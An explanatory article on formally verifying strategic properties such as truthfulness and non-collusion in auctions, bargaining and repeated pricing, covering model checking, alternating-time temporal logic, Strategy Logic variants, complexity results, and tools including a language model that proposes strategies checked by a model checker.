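# Formal verification of strategic properties in automated negotiation and bidding

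## Bidding, bargaining and pricing as games that can be checked

Formal verification uses mathematical logic, nearly always with the help of software, to establish that a system has a stated property in every case the system's description allows. Engineers developed it for circuits, communication protocols and programs, and since the 2000s computer scientists have also applied it to auctions, negotiations and markets. The participants in these systems are often agents, which are programs that choose bids, prices or offers for an owner. Owners and regulators want to answer strategic questions about them, such as whether a bidder could gain by misstating what an item is worth to it, or whether two sellers could both profit by keeping prices up.

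Trial runs answer these questions only for the cases somebody thought to try, while exhaustive analysis also covers unusual cases. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) gives the example of a randomised protocol for managing energy use among many participants. Analysing the protocol as a game exposed weaknesses that appear when some participants behave selfishly, and a simple incentive scheme then helped reduce them.

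### Three settings

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. Under the first-price rule the winner pays its own bid, and under the second-price rule it pays the highest losing bid. Klemperer (1999) counts both among the four standard auction types, along with the open ascending auction and the descending "Dutch" auction, in which the price falls until a bidder accepts it. The sealed forms can stand in for the open ones. Vickrey (1961) pointed out in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that choosing a first-price bid is the same problem as choosing when to stop a falling price. He proposed the second-price rule as the sealed counterpart of the ascending auction, where bidding stops at roughly the second-highest bidder's value. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the rule's use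 from nineteenth-century stamp collecting to e-commerce.

Bargaining also has a standard model. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players divide a pie of size 1 by taking turns to propose a split until one accepts the other's proposal. They could bargain forever if delay didn't matter, so the model assumes that a share received one round later is worth only a fraction as much, d₁ for player 1 and d₂ for player 2. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 2 will accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting for its own turn, so player 1 need offer only d₂y, and 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Solving these equations gives x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), which Rubinstein proved is the only solution. If both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 of the pie.

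If each round instead costs the players a fixed amount, the outcome is much more sensitive to small changes in the model. A first proposer whose cost is 0.01, facing a rival whose cost is 0.02, takes the whole pie. If the two costs are swapped, the first proposer keeps only 0.01. A proof about a bargaining model can therefore depend on a modelling choice that looks minor.

The third setting is repeated pricing. In each round, sellers post prices simultaneously, customers buy, and each seller sees what the others charged. Unlike in a single auction, a seller can reward or punish a rival by basing its current price on what the rival charged in earlier rounds.

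### Players, strategies and equilibria

In a game model, each agent that makes decisions is a player. A player chooses actions, such as a bid, an offer, a reply to an offer or a price. Its strategy is a rule that gives its next action for every situation it can observe. Its payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for it, such as a bargainer's share of the amount being divided, a seller's profit or, for a winning bidder, the value of the item minus the price.

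A bidder's private valuation is what the item is worth to that bidder, and only that bidder knows it. Rivals therefore act under imperfect information, meaning that they cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in another bidder's valuation. A bidding strategy is also therefore a function that assigns a bid to each valuation the bidder might have, rather than a single bid.

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. Many games have no dominant strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, every choice loses to something. A Nash equilibrium asks for less: it is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by changing its own. Two cars that meet on a narrow lane are in equilibrium if both keep left, and equally if both keep right, though neither driver has a dominant strategy. (Rubinstein's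 solution is an equilibrium of a stricter sort, in which no player gains by changing its strategy at any later point in the bargaining either.)

The first-price auction shows the difference between the two ideas. Suppose that each bidder's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Vickrey found that with N bidders the equilibrium is for each to bid (N − 1)/N of its valuation, so with two bidders each bids half. To check the two-bidder case, suppose the rival bids half its valuation. A bid of b, up to one half, then wins with probability 2b, so the expected gain for a bidder with valuation v is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. But the best bid depends on how the rival bids. Against a rival who always bids 0.1, a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 should bid slightly more than 0.1, not 0.4.

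Vickrey argued that under the second-price rule, each bidder does best to bid its full valuation and does not need to estimate what the others will do. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when reporting one's true valuation is a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice whatever the others do. This matters for bidding software because its owner seldom knows who wrote the other programs. An equilibrium guarantee holds only while the other agents keep to their part of the equilibrium, whereas the guarantee of a dominant strategy does not depend on their behavior.

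### Two small games

Two games small enough to work through by hand can serve as test cases for these definitions.

In the auction, each of two bidders has a valuation of 1, 2 or 3 and bids 1, 2 or 3. The higher bid wins, and ties go to bidder 1. The winner's payoff is its valuation minus the price, and the loser's payoff is 0. If bidder 1 has a valuation of 3 and bids 3 while bidder 2 bids 1, bidder 1 pays 3 under the first-price rule, for a payoff of 0, and 1 under the second-price rule, for a payoff of 2. A strategy assigns one of three bids to each of three valuations, so each bidder has 27 strategies.

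In the pricing game, two sellers each choose High or Low in every round. Each cell gives seller 1's payoff for the round, then seller 2's.

| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller 1: Low** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both games fit the concurrent game structure, a type of model that *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defined. It is a finite graph whose nodes are states, each labelled with the basic facts true in it, such as "bidder 1 has won". In each state every player has a set of available moves, all players move at once, and their joint choice determines the next state.

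The pricing game can be modelled with five states, a start state and one for each pair of prices the sellers may just have charged. Each state has four possible joint moves, giving 20 transitions. A seller's strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and there are 2⁵ = 32 such strategies. There are far more strategies that also depend on earlier states. The auction has nine possible starting states, one for each pair of valuations, and nine possible pairs of bids from each, giving 81 cases.

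In bargaining, the players take turns. Alur and colleagues treat turn-taking as a special case of concurrent games, in which only one player has a real choice in any given state. Parker separates the two kinds of game because concurrent games are harder to solve. When players move simultaneously, the best strategy may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Model checking

Model checking is automatic, exhaustive testing of whether a formula holds in a model. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed it independently in the early 1980s. The user supplies a finite model and a formula that expresses the desired property, and a program searches the model's states to determine whether the formula holds. If it doesn't, most tools also produce a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. In Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's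 *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke remarks that some people use the method only for the counterexamples.

The formulas come from temporal logic, a notation for how facts change over time. It has four main operators:

- "next p" holds if p is true in the next state;
- "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that;
- "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later point;
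- "always p" holds if p is true now and at every later point.

*ATL\*AS* (2025), which presents a recent tool for verifying strategic abilities, takes "next" and "until" as basic. It defines "eventually p" as "true until p" and "always p" as "not eventually not p". An auctioneer might require "always not (bidder 1 has won and bidder 2 has won)", and a bargaining protocol might require "no payment until acceptance".

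When a system can develop in several ways, the specification must also state whether the property should hold on every path or only on some path. A simplified negotiation illustrates both this difference and how the search works. The model has three states: A's offer is on the table, B's offer is on the table, or there is a deal. From either offer, the other side can accept, which leads to the deal, or reject and make a counter-offer. The formula to check is "on every path, eventually a deal".

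The checker first marks the deal state, where the goal is already true. It then marks any state whose arrows all lead to marked states, and repeats this until nothing changes. Neither offer state qualifies, because each has an arrow to the other. The starting state therefore stays unmarked, and the formula is false. The counterexample is an endless exchange of counter-offers. For the weaker formula "on some path, eventually a deal", the checker marks any state with at least one arrow to a marked state. Both offer states have one, so the formula is true.

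Suppose the designer adds a deadline, so that talks end with the third offer whether or not anyone accepts it. The formula "on every path, eventually the talks are over" now comes out true. The checker marks the closed state, then the third offer, then the second, then the first. (A deal is still not inevitable. The parties can let the deadline pass.)

"Some path" describes what all the players could bring about together, and "every path" describes what none of them can prevent. To express whether the buyer alone can secure a deal, even if the seller doesn't help, we need a logic that can refer to players and their strategies, such as Strategy Logic.

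Clarke and colleagues report that, for formulas of the kind just used, running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. But the model can be very large, because a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, a problem known as state explosion. Dima and Jamroga (2022), in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, draw a model of voting under coercion that has 15 states with one voter and 225 with two. The small auction's 81 cases become about 3.5 billion with ten bidders, even if there are still only three possible valuations and bids. According to Clarke and colleagues, plain state-by-state search can comfortably handle around a million states. For larger models, tools use compact encodings of large sets of states, or abstraction, which replaces the model with a smaller one that leaves out inessential detail.

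Abstraction can work very well on auctions. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) describes how Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos used the model checker SPIN in 2009 to verify that the second-price auction is strategy-proof. They reduced the possible bids to three cases, in which a bid is above, equal to or below the bidder's valuation. SPIN then verified the property for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second. The researchers had to prove by hand that the three cases faithfully represent the original auction, because SPIN could not show this.

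### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. A person or another program supplies the proof in a formal language. Because the assistant does not enumerate states, the theorem can cover infinitely many cases. Kerber and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction with any number of bidders above one and any non-negative real valuations.

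The textbook proof was not detailed enough for Isabelle. It covers bids below the valuation and dismisses bids above it with the words "by symmetric argument". Kerber and colleagues had to spell that argument out, and they rearranged the proof into four cases, according to whether the truthful bid and the alternative bid each win or lose. The Isabelle version took 404 lines of code in six files. After adjustment for layout and naming, it was about 1.1 times the size of their written proof, which was unusually detailed; a factor of around four is more typical.

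Formalising a proof can be worth the labour because it exposes gaps. When Tobias Nipkow formalised published proofs of Arrow's theorem on voting, he found two places in one of them where the argument left out material he needed, and the author repaired both. A proof assistant is less helpful than a model checker when the claim is false. A failed proof may mean that the theorem is wrong or merely that nobody has found the right argument, whereas a model checker that refutes a formula can usually produce a run that violates it. Clarke and colleagues think that, because "most programs are wrong", this difference helps explain why industry took up model checking faster.

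Neither tool can check whether a description matches the auction somebody actually runs. If the model omits a move that real bidders have, such as withdrawing a bid, the proof does not cover it. Dima and Jamroga say that one benefit of formal work is that it exposes such unstated assumptions, and they add that any proof holds only under those assumptions.

### Rules, single agents and groups

A proof may be about the rules of a game, one agent that plays it, or a group of agents. People often don't say which they mean, and this causes much of the confusion between truthfulness and non-collusion.

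"In the second-price auction, bidding one's valuation is dominant" is a statement about the auction's rules, and it holds however the programs in the market actually bid. "This program always bids its owner's valuation" is a statement about one agent, and it must be proved from the program's code or a model of its behaviour. Neither statement implies the other. A program can bid truthfully in a first-price auction, where doing so guarantees it a gain of zero, and a badly written program can misreport in a second-price auction and leave its owner worse off. The two properties are easy to confuse because the word "truthful" is used for both auctions and bidders.

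Observing a single agent can also provide evidence about it, but unlike a proof, this evidence doesn't cover everything the agent could do. Kerber and colleagues mention a study in which Xu and Cheng used SPIN to search records of real auctions for signs of shill bidding, which means placing sham bids to push up the price. For agents built on language models, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that checks messages against fixed conditions during a negotiation. The software deliberately omits proofs over the full state space so that it is fast enough for live use.

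Strategy-proofness protects only against a bidder who deviates alone, so resistance to collusion must be stated as a separate property. Vickrey's argument for bidding the full valuation assumes "the absence of collusion among bidders". If the runner-up agrees to bid low, the winner pays less and the two can share the saving. The group can also include people who are not bidders. Vickrey worried that the seller's representative might show the winning bid to the runner-up, together with a bribe to keep quiet, so that the third-highest bid would set the price. Neither scheme contradicts strategy-proofness, because no bidder has found a better way to bid on its own.

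Claims about groups are also harder to check. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) studies auctions where news of the sale spreads between participants, and adds to its logic an operator for what a coalition can achieve whatever everybody else does. In a finite auction, one can replace the operator with a list of every joint choice of the coalition and, for each, every joint choice of the others, but these lists grow quickly. Adding the operator makes model checking PSPACE-complete, which means that all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

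In the pricing game, whether the two sellers end up at High, High round after round depends on both strategies together. The same program may hold prices up against one rival and compete hard against another, so certifying each program separately is generally not enough to establish non-collusion. Some relevant facts can still be checked one program at a time, for example that seller 1's program never sends seller 2 a message.

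## What agents can force, and how to state it

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, can express whether a buyer can secure a deal without the seller's help. Alur and colleagues designed it for concurrent game structures. It keeps the temporal operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", and puts the names of the players in a group in front of them. The formula ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ eventually deal means that the buyer has a strategy that leads to a deal whatever the seller does.

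### What a group can guarantee

In ATL, a player's strategy assigns a move to every possible history, which is the sequence of states so far. The outcomes of a group's strategies are all the paths that can occur when its members follow those strategies and everyone else moves freely. The formula ⟨⟨group⟩⟩ goal is true if the members have strategies for which every outcome satisfies the goal. It means "the goal holds on some path" if the group contains all the players, and "the goal holds on every path" if the group is empty.

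The checker again works backwards from the goal, but now it marks a state if the group has a joint move there that leads to a marked state whatever the others do. In the simplified negotiation, now between a buyer and a seller, the checker first marks the deal. When the seller's offer is on the table, the buyer can accept it, so the checker marks that state. When the buyer's offer is on the table, the seller can either accept, which gives a deal, or make a counter-offer, which leads to the state just marked. The checker therefore marks this state too, and the formula is true. The buyer can always get a deal by accepting whatever the seller proposes.

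That guarantee is of limited use because the formula doesn't specify the terms of the deal. If the model has separate states for a deal on the buyer's terms and a deal on the seller's terms, then ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ eventually (deal on the buyer's terms) is false, because the seller can answer every offer with a counter-offer.

In the pricing game, each state can carry labels for the prices the sellers have just charged and what they have just earned. Some formulas evaluated at the start are:

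| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨seller 1⟩⟩ next (seller 1 has just earned at least 1) | Yes | Low earns 3 or 1 |
| ⟨⟨seller 1⟩⟩ eventually (seller 1 has just earned at least 2) | No | Seller 2 can choose Low in every round |
| ⟨⟨seller 2⟩⟩ always (seller 1 has not just earned more than 1) | Yes | Seller 2 chooses Low in every round |
| ⟨⟨seller 1⟩⟩ always (nobody has just charged Low) | No | Seller 2 can choose Low |
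| ⟨⟨seller 1, seller 2⟩⟩ always (nobody has just charged Low) | Yes | Both choose High in every round |

The two sellers can keep prices up only by acting together. Each can also hold the other's earnings down to 1 or less, which makes a threat of punishment possible.

Designers often want agents to be unable to do certain things. Dima and Jamroga equate a system's functionality with authorised users' ability to complete some tasks, and its security with unauthorised users' inability to complete certain tasks. An auctioneer might want every bidder to be able to submit a bid, and no bidder to be able to learn a rival's bid before the deadline.

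### What ATL leaves out

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction or a voting procedure, that turns participants' choices into an outcome. In *Logic for Mechanism Design – A Manifesto* (2003), Marc Pauly and Michael Wooldridge proposed using logics like ATL to specify mechanisms and check them automatically. They used two case studies based on voting to show that ATL could express some of the properties a designer would care about. They thought auctions would also make good test cases, because auctions are complex enough to need verification but simple enough to verify.

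They also complained that preferences, strategies and equilibrium notions "so far are inadequately represented", both in the models and in the logical languages (quoted in Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021, *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*). *Logic for Automated Mechanism Design* (Wooldridge, 2007) surveys the work that followed, including extensions of ATL for incomplete information, preferences and statements about which coalitions have an ability.

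The pricing game shows why equilibrium is hard to express in ATL. ATL can express that the two sellers can keep prices High, but not whether one of them would gain by leaving the arrangement. To express that, we need to hold seller 2's strategy fixed and compare seller 1's alternatives against it. But the operator ⟨⟨seller 1⟩⟩ always lets seller 2 move freely, and it does not name seller 1's strategy, so the rest of the formula cannot refer to it. Payoffs are also awkward to express because every fact is either true or false and a formula can only test one threshold at a time. Researchers have used a version of ATL with quantification over data to study manipulation and collusion in auctions, but according to Maubert and colleagues, even that version cannot express dominance.

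### Strategies as variables

Strategy Logic, which Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced and Fabio Mogavero and colleagues later generalised, gives strategies names. Its formulas combine four ingredients:

- basic facts, joined by "not" and "and";
- the temporal operators "next" and "until", from which "eventually" and "always" follow as before;
- the quantifier ∃x, "there is a strategy x such that", and its counterpart ∀x, "for every strategy x";
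- the binding (a, x), which means that agent a follows strategy x.

Once every agent has a strategy, the game can unfold in only one way, so there is no need to add "on some path" or "on every path". For a single round, the ATL formula ⟨⟨seller 1⟩⟩ next p becomes

∃x ∀y (seller 1, x)(seller 2, y) next p.

The order of the quantifiers matters. In rock-paper-scissors, the formula ∀x ∃y (player 1, x)(player 2, y) next (player 2 wins) is true because every choice loses to some other choice. Swapping the quantifiers to ∃y ∀x makes it false, because player 2 has no single choice that beats everything player 1 could play.

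A formula can also bind one strategy to several agents. For example, ∃x (seller 1, x)(seller 2, x) always (nobody has just charged Low) means that some pricing rule keeps prices High if both sellers use it. This is true because "always choose High" is such a rule. Such formulas could describe competitors who run the same pricing program.

To state that a pair of strategies x₁ and x₂ is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot pricing game, let "u₁ ≥ v" be the fact that seller 1 has just earned at least v. For each v from 1 to 3, we require

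∀y [ (seller 1, y)(seller 2, x₂) next (u₁ ≥ v) → (seller 1, x₁)(seller 2, x₂) next (u₁ ≥ v) ],

and we require the same for seller 2 with the roles exchanged. In words, any payoff that a seller could reach by changing its own strategy is one that it already reaches. In a single round a strategy is just a price, so there are only four pairs to check:

| Seller 1, seller 2 | Seller 1 earns now / after switching | Seller 2 earns now / after switching | Equilibrium? |
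|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | No |
| High, Low | 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 | No |
| Low, High | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | No |
| Low, Low | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Yes |

The pair High, High fails at v = 3, because seller 1 earns only 2 and could earn 3 by switching to Low. So the pair is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, although the sellers can reach it together, as ATL already showed.

### Payoffs and private information

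Checking one threshold at a time becomes clumsy when there are many possible payoffs. Patricia Bouyer and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with SL[F], a version of Strategy Logic in which a formula has a numerical value instead of being true or false. The F stands for a set of functions, such as subtraction and comparison, that formulas may use. Maubert and colleagues extended SL[F] to SLK[F] by adding private information and knowledge.

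Every basic fact in SLK[F] has a value between −1 and 1 in each state. It can be a price, a payment or a valuation, scaled to fit, or an ordinary fact, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The value of a longer formula follows from the values of its parts:

- "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign;
- "there is a strategy" takes the maximum over all strategies the agent could use, and "for every strategy" takes the minimum;
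- "eventually" takes the maximum over the present and all future states, and "always" takes the minimum;
- "agent a knows that p" takes the minimum of p over all the states that a cannot tell apart from the current one.

If the only values are −1 and 1 and the only functions are "not" and "or", these rules reduce to ordinary true-or-false logic.

We can divide the payoffs in the pricing game by 3 to fit the scale. The value of the formula ∃x ∀y (seller 1, x)(seller 2, y) next u₁ is then the best payoff that seller 1 can guarantee in one round. Seller 1's worst case is 0 if it chooses High and 1/3 if it chooses Low, so the value is 1/3. This corresponds to the payoff of 1 that we found by trying thresholds in the ATL formulas.

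The Nash formula also becomes shorter. Maubert and colleagues use a comparison function that returns 1 if its first argument is no greater than its second, and −1 otherwise. For each agent and each alternative strategy, the formula compares the agent's final payoff if it switches with its final payoff if it stays. They write the final payoff as "eventually (the game is over and u)", where "and" takes the smaller of the two values. Before the end, "the game is over" has the value −1, so the result is −1. At the end it has the value 1, which leaves u.

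SLK[F] accounts for private information by restricting agents to uniform strategies. A uniform strategy takes the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. In the small auction, bidder 1 sees only its own valuation, so it has 3³ = 27 uniform strategies. If it could see both valuations, it could choose a bid separately for each of the nine starting states, which would give it 3⁹ = 19,683 strategies.

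Maubert and colleagues' main example is the descending auction. A state records the current price, who has won the item, whether the auction is over and each bidder's valuation. In each round every bidder either bids or waits, and a fixed order settles ties. Each bidder sees everything except the others' valuations, so a uniform strategy can depend on the price and the bidder's own valuation. Memoryless strategies are enough because the current state records all the relevant history.

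A uniform strategy can still succeed by luck. Suppose that in the small first-price auction bidder 1 has a valuation of 3, and bidder 2 always bids its own valuation. Because ties go to bidder 1, its lowest winning bid equals bidder 2's bid. The uniform strategy "bid 1" wins at the lowest price if bidder 2's valuation is 1, "bid 2" does if it is 2, and "bid 3" does if it is 3. A checker that looks at one starting state at a time will report that bidder 1 has a strategy that wins at the lowest price in all three cases. Yet no single bid does so in all three, and bidder 1 does not know which case it is in. Putting the knowledge operator after the quantifier fixes this: "there is a strategy x such that bidder 1 knows that x wins at the lowest price". The same x must then work in every state that bidder 1 considers possible. Logicians call the weaker reading objective and the stronger one subjective.

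The Nash formula needs similar care because Maubert and colleagues evaluate it separately for each combination of valuations. They also leave out probabilistic beliefs. In Vickrey's first-price equilibrium, each bidder maximises its average payoff over the valuations its rivals might have, but SLK[F] takes minimums over unknown valuations and has no direct way to compute that average.

It can, however, relate an auctioneer's revenue to what the bidders know. Jing Chen and Silvio Micali designed an auction whose revenue in equilibrium comes within a small amount of a target based on the bidders' knowledge. Each bidder has a "sure maximum", the largest amount that the bidder is certain at least one valuation reaches. The target is the second-highest sure maximum. Suppose two bidders value an item at 2 and 3 and each knows only its own valuation. Their sure maximums are 2 and 3, so the target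 is 2. If the first bidder learns that the other's valuation is 3, its sure maximum rises to 3 and so does the target. In SLK[F], a sure maximum is written as "bidder a knows (the highest valuation)", with "knows" read as a minimum.

### Strategies simple enough to use

A memoryless strategy can be any table that assigns actions to states, however irregular. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano argued that such tables may suit a powerful computer but are a poor model of people and of programs with limited memory. They proposed natural strategies, ordered lists of rules that each have a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last rule's condition is always true, so some rule always applies. The complexity of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions.

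In the pricing game, the strategy "if the rival has just charged Low, choose Low; otherwise, choose High" has complexity 2, with one symbol for the fact about the rival and one for the condition that is always true. "Choose Low" alone has complexity 1. In natural strategies with recall, a condition can also describe a pattern in the history, such as "these prices have occurred before".

Belardinelli, Mittelmann and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions*, apply the idea to the auctions in which search engines sell advertising. An auction takes place whenever somebody searches for the keyword, so advertisers can keep adjusting their bids and could in principle use very elaborate strategies to reward and punish each other. In practice, an advertiser wants a strategy that is easy to run and understand. Search engines may also rule out elaborate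 strategies. Belardinelli and colleagues quote Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, who point out that search engines must authorise bidding software and are unlikely to permit strategies that would let advertisers collude and substantially reduce revenue.

In the most common type of keyword auction, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second slot, and so on. Each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser one place below. One natural strategy is balanced bidding. The advertiser assumes the other bids will stay the same and picks the slot that would be most profitable at current prices. It then bids the amount at which it would profit equally from getting that slot at its current price or the next slot up at the price of its own bid.

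Suppose a click is worth 1 to the advertiser. The top slot gets a click from 20% of searches and costs 0.80 per click, while the second slot gets a click from 10% and costs 0.40. The expected profit per search is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the top slot and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in the second, so the advertiser aims for the second. Its bid b must satisfy 0.2 × (1 − b) = 0.06, which gives b = 0.70. This puts pressure on the advertiser above, which has to pay 0.70 per click. The balanced bidder won't regret its bid if that advertiser drops its own and leaves it the top slot.

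Belardinelli and colleagues use their logic, NatSL[F], to express whether such strategies converge. The formula has the form "eventually always p", where p describes a stable outcome with the same allocation and payments as a well-known strategy-proof auction. If all advertisers use balanced bidding and update their bids simultaneously, the market reaches this outcome when there are two slots, but it can cycle between outcomes when there are three or more. A restricted version, in which advertisers never aim for a better slot than the one they have, always converges. So does a version with memory, which starts with ordinary balanced bidding and switches to the restricted version when an earlier outcome recurs. Belardinelli and colleagues derive these results by hand, largely from an earlier analysis by Matthew Cary and colleagues, and leave a model checker for NatSL[F] to future work.

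Limiting complexity also changes what an equilibrium means. In NatSL[F] the Nash formula has a bound k, and a set of strategies satisfies it if no agent can gain by switching to a strategy of complexity at most k. With k = 1 in the pricing game, the only deviations that count are charging High in every round and charging Low in every round. A seller might still gain from a more complicated deviation. Ignoring such deviations may be reasonable if no rival could run them, but a certificate that relies on this should include the value of k.

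Belardinelli and colleagues prove that neither NatSL[F] nor SL[F] can express everything the other can. A natural strategy can react only to facts that appear in its conditions, so it must act the same way in two states with the same labels, even if an unrestricted strategy could treat them differently. In the other direction, SL[F] cannot express that no simple strategy succeeds.

### What checking costs

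Alur and colleagues showed that, with perfect information, ATL can be checked in time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. Checking ATL*, which allows any combination of temporal operators after the group's name, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, mostly because of the length of the formula.

Private information makes ATL harder to check because the marking procedure no longer works. The procedure picks a good move separately for each state, but a uniform strategy must use the same move in all states that look alike to the agent. A move that succeeds in one may fail in another, so the checker has to consider whole strategies. In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga regard ATL with imperfect information and memoryless strategies as arguably the most appropriate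 variant for multi-agent systems. Even the easier versions of this checking problem are complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems one could solve quickly with repeated calls to a solver for Boolean satisfiability.

If agents have private information and remember the whole history, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Alur and colleagues prove this for groups of cooperating players, even when the players take turns, using a result they credit to Mihalis Yannakakis. For a single player, the problem is decidable in exponential time. Checking what a bidding ring can force in an endlessly repeated auction, when its members have private valuations and long memories, therefore belongs to a class of problems with no general algorithm. A one-off auction with a fixed maximum number of rounds avoids this difficulty because it has only finitely many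 histories.

Maubert and colleagues restrict SLK[F] to memoryless strategies and prove that model checking is then PSPACE-complete, provided the functions in F are not too hard to compute. Membership in PSPACE means the memory needed grows only polynomially. The checker can try the strategies one at a time, storing only the current strategy and the best value so far. When all strategies are memoryless, the game starts repeating after at most as many steps as there are states, so the checker needs to follow it only that far.

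Checking can still take an enormous amount of time. Each seller in the pricing game has 32 memoryless strategies, so there are 1,024 pairs. To find all the equilibria by brute force, a checker would compare each pair with 32 alternatives for each seller, or 65,536 comparisons in total. With 20 states and two prices, each seller would have about a million strategies, making about a trillion pairs. Model checking for NatSL[F] is also PSPACE-complete, even for strategies with recall, because the bound k keeps each strategy small.

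These results measure cost against a model that lists every state, but users rarely write models that way. They describe a system with variables and rules, and the tool works out the states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, determine the cost relative to the size of such a description. Twenty yes-or-no variables can produce 2²⁰ states, or about a million, so merely writing down one memoryless strategy can take a million entries. The costs for the main logics are:

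| Logic | Model with every state listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, perfect information | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information, memoryless | Δ₂P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge, memoryless | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information, full memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P^NEXP is the class solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. AEXP(poly) is the class solvable in exponential time by a computation that can alternate a polynomial number of times between "there is" and "for every", much as a Strategy Logic formula does. He and colleagues show that Strategy Logic reaches this complexity even without knowledge operators or "until".

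The P^NEXP result corrects a proof by Huang, Chen and Su, who had put the problem in NEXP. Their hardness proof used a single-step formula, for which checking is only PSPACE-complete, and their upper-bound proof established a weaker bound than they claimed. He and colleagues also found that the objective and subjective readings of ability can differ in complexity. For single-step goals on compact descriptions, deciding whether a group has a move that works from the actual state is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether it has a move that works from every state its members consider possible is P^NEXP-complete.

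The table lists worst cases, and a particular auction may be much easier. But these worst cases explain why published examples tend to be small and why a fast result on one auction does not imply a fast result on the next.

### Tools, and a language model that proposes strategies

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. Its extension MCMAS-SLK, by Petr Čermák and colleagues, accepts formulas of Strategy Logic with knowledge and memoryless strategies. Both take compact descriptions as input, so He and colleagues regard their figures as the relevant ones for these tools. VITAMIN, by Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone, is a newer, modular, open-source checker that supports several logics, including NatATL, the version of ATL for natural strategies.

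Most of the work in NatATL is finding a strategy. For memoryless strategies of complexity at most k, the number of candidates is bounded by an expression of the form (p + b)^(k²) × m^k, where p is the number of basic facts, b the number of logical connectives and m the number of actions. With four facts, three connectives and two actions, this equals 9,604 for k = 2 and about 4 × 10²² for k = 5. Checking a candidate is comparatively easy, because the tool can delete every transition the strategy rules out and check what remains.

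Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*. They give the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B a description of the game, the group, the goal and the bound k, and ask it for a list of rules. A program checks the format, and VITAMIN then checks whether the strategy achieves the goal within the bound. If it doesn't, the language model is told why and may try again. The system accepts only strategies that VITAMIN has verified, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false certificate, assuming VITAMIN is correct.

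To test the system, the researchers built a collection of 4,211 games with goals. Five experts wrote the first examples by hand, in areas such as robotics, logistics and traffic management, and a program generated variants. The researchers kept all variants of an example together, in either the development data or the test data. The system was right on 92% of 1,411 test cases. In 41 of the cases it got wrong, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected, and in 72 it failed to find a strategy although one seemed to exist.

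The 92% figure leaves out 51 cases in which the language model ran out of space before finishing its answer. If they count as failures, accuracy falls to about 89%. The count of 72 may be too high, because the researchers used ordinary ATL to decide whether a strategy existed. Ordinary ATL ignores the bound on complexity, so some of these cases may have had no sufficiently simple strategy to find. A failure to find a strategy therefore doesn't prove that none exists unless the ATL check also rules one out. This matters for security properties, where the aim is to show that an attacker has no successful strategy.

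The researchers also compared running times with NatSTV, an earlier exhaustive search tool. NatSTV took about 0.8 seconds on a model with 6 states and 312.5 seconds on one with 12, and it timed out at 14. The new system needed about 70 seconds for 6 states but only about 200 seconds for 50 states, a group of 11 agents and a bound of 100. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because an exhaustive search that finishes can establish that no strategy exists, and a higher bound allows more strategies to succeed. A 50-state model is also small, since even the small auction has 81 cases.

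## What happens if every agent acts rationally

ATL and Strategy Logic can express what agents can bring about, but people who run or regulate a market usually want to know what the agents will do. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of eBay, where auctions have fixed deadlines and bidders try to wait until the last moment to bid. A model checker given only the rules will find runs with and without these late bids. The rules don't make either kind of run more likely, so predicting the late bids requires information about what the bidders want.

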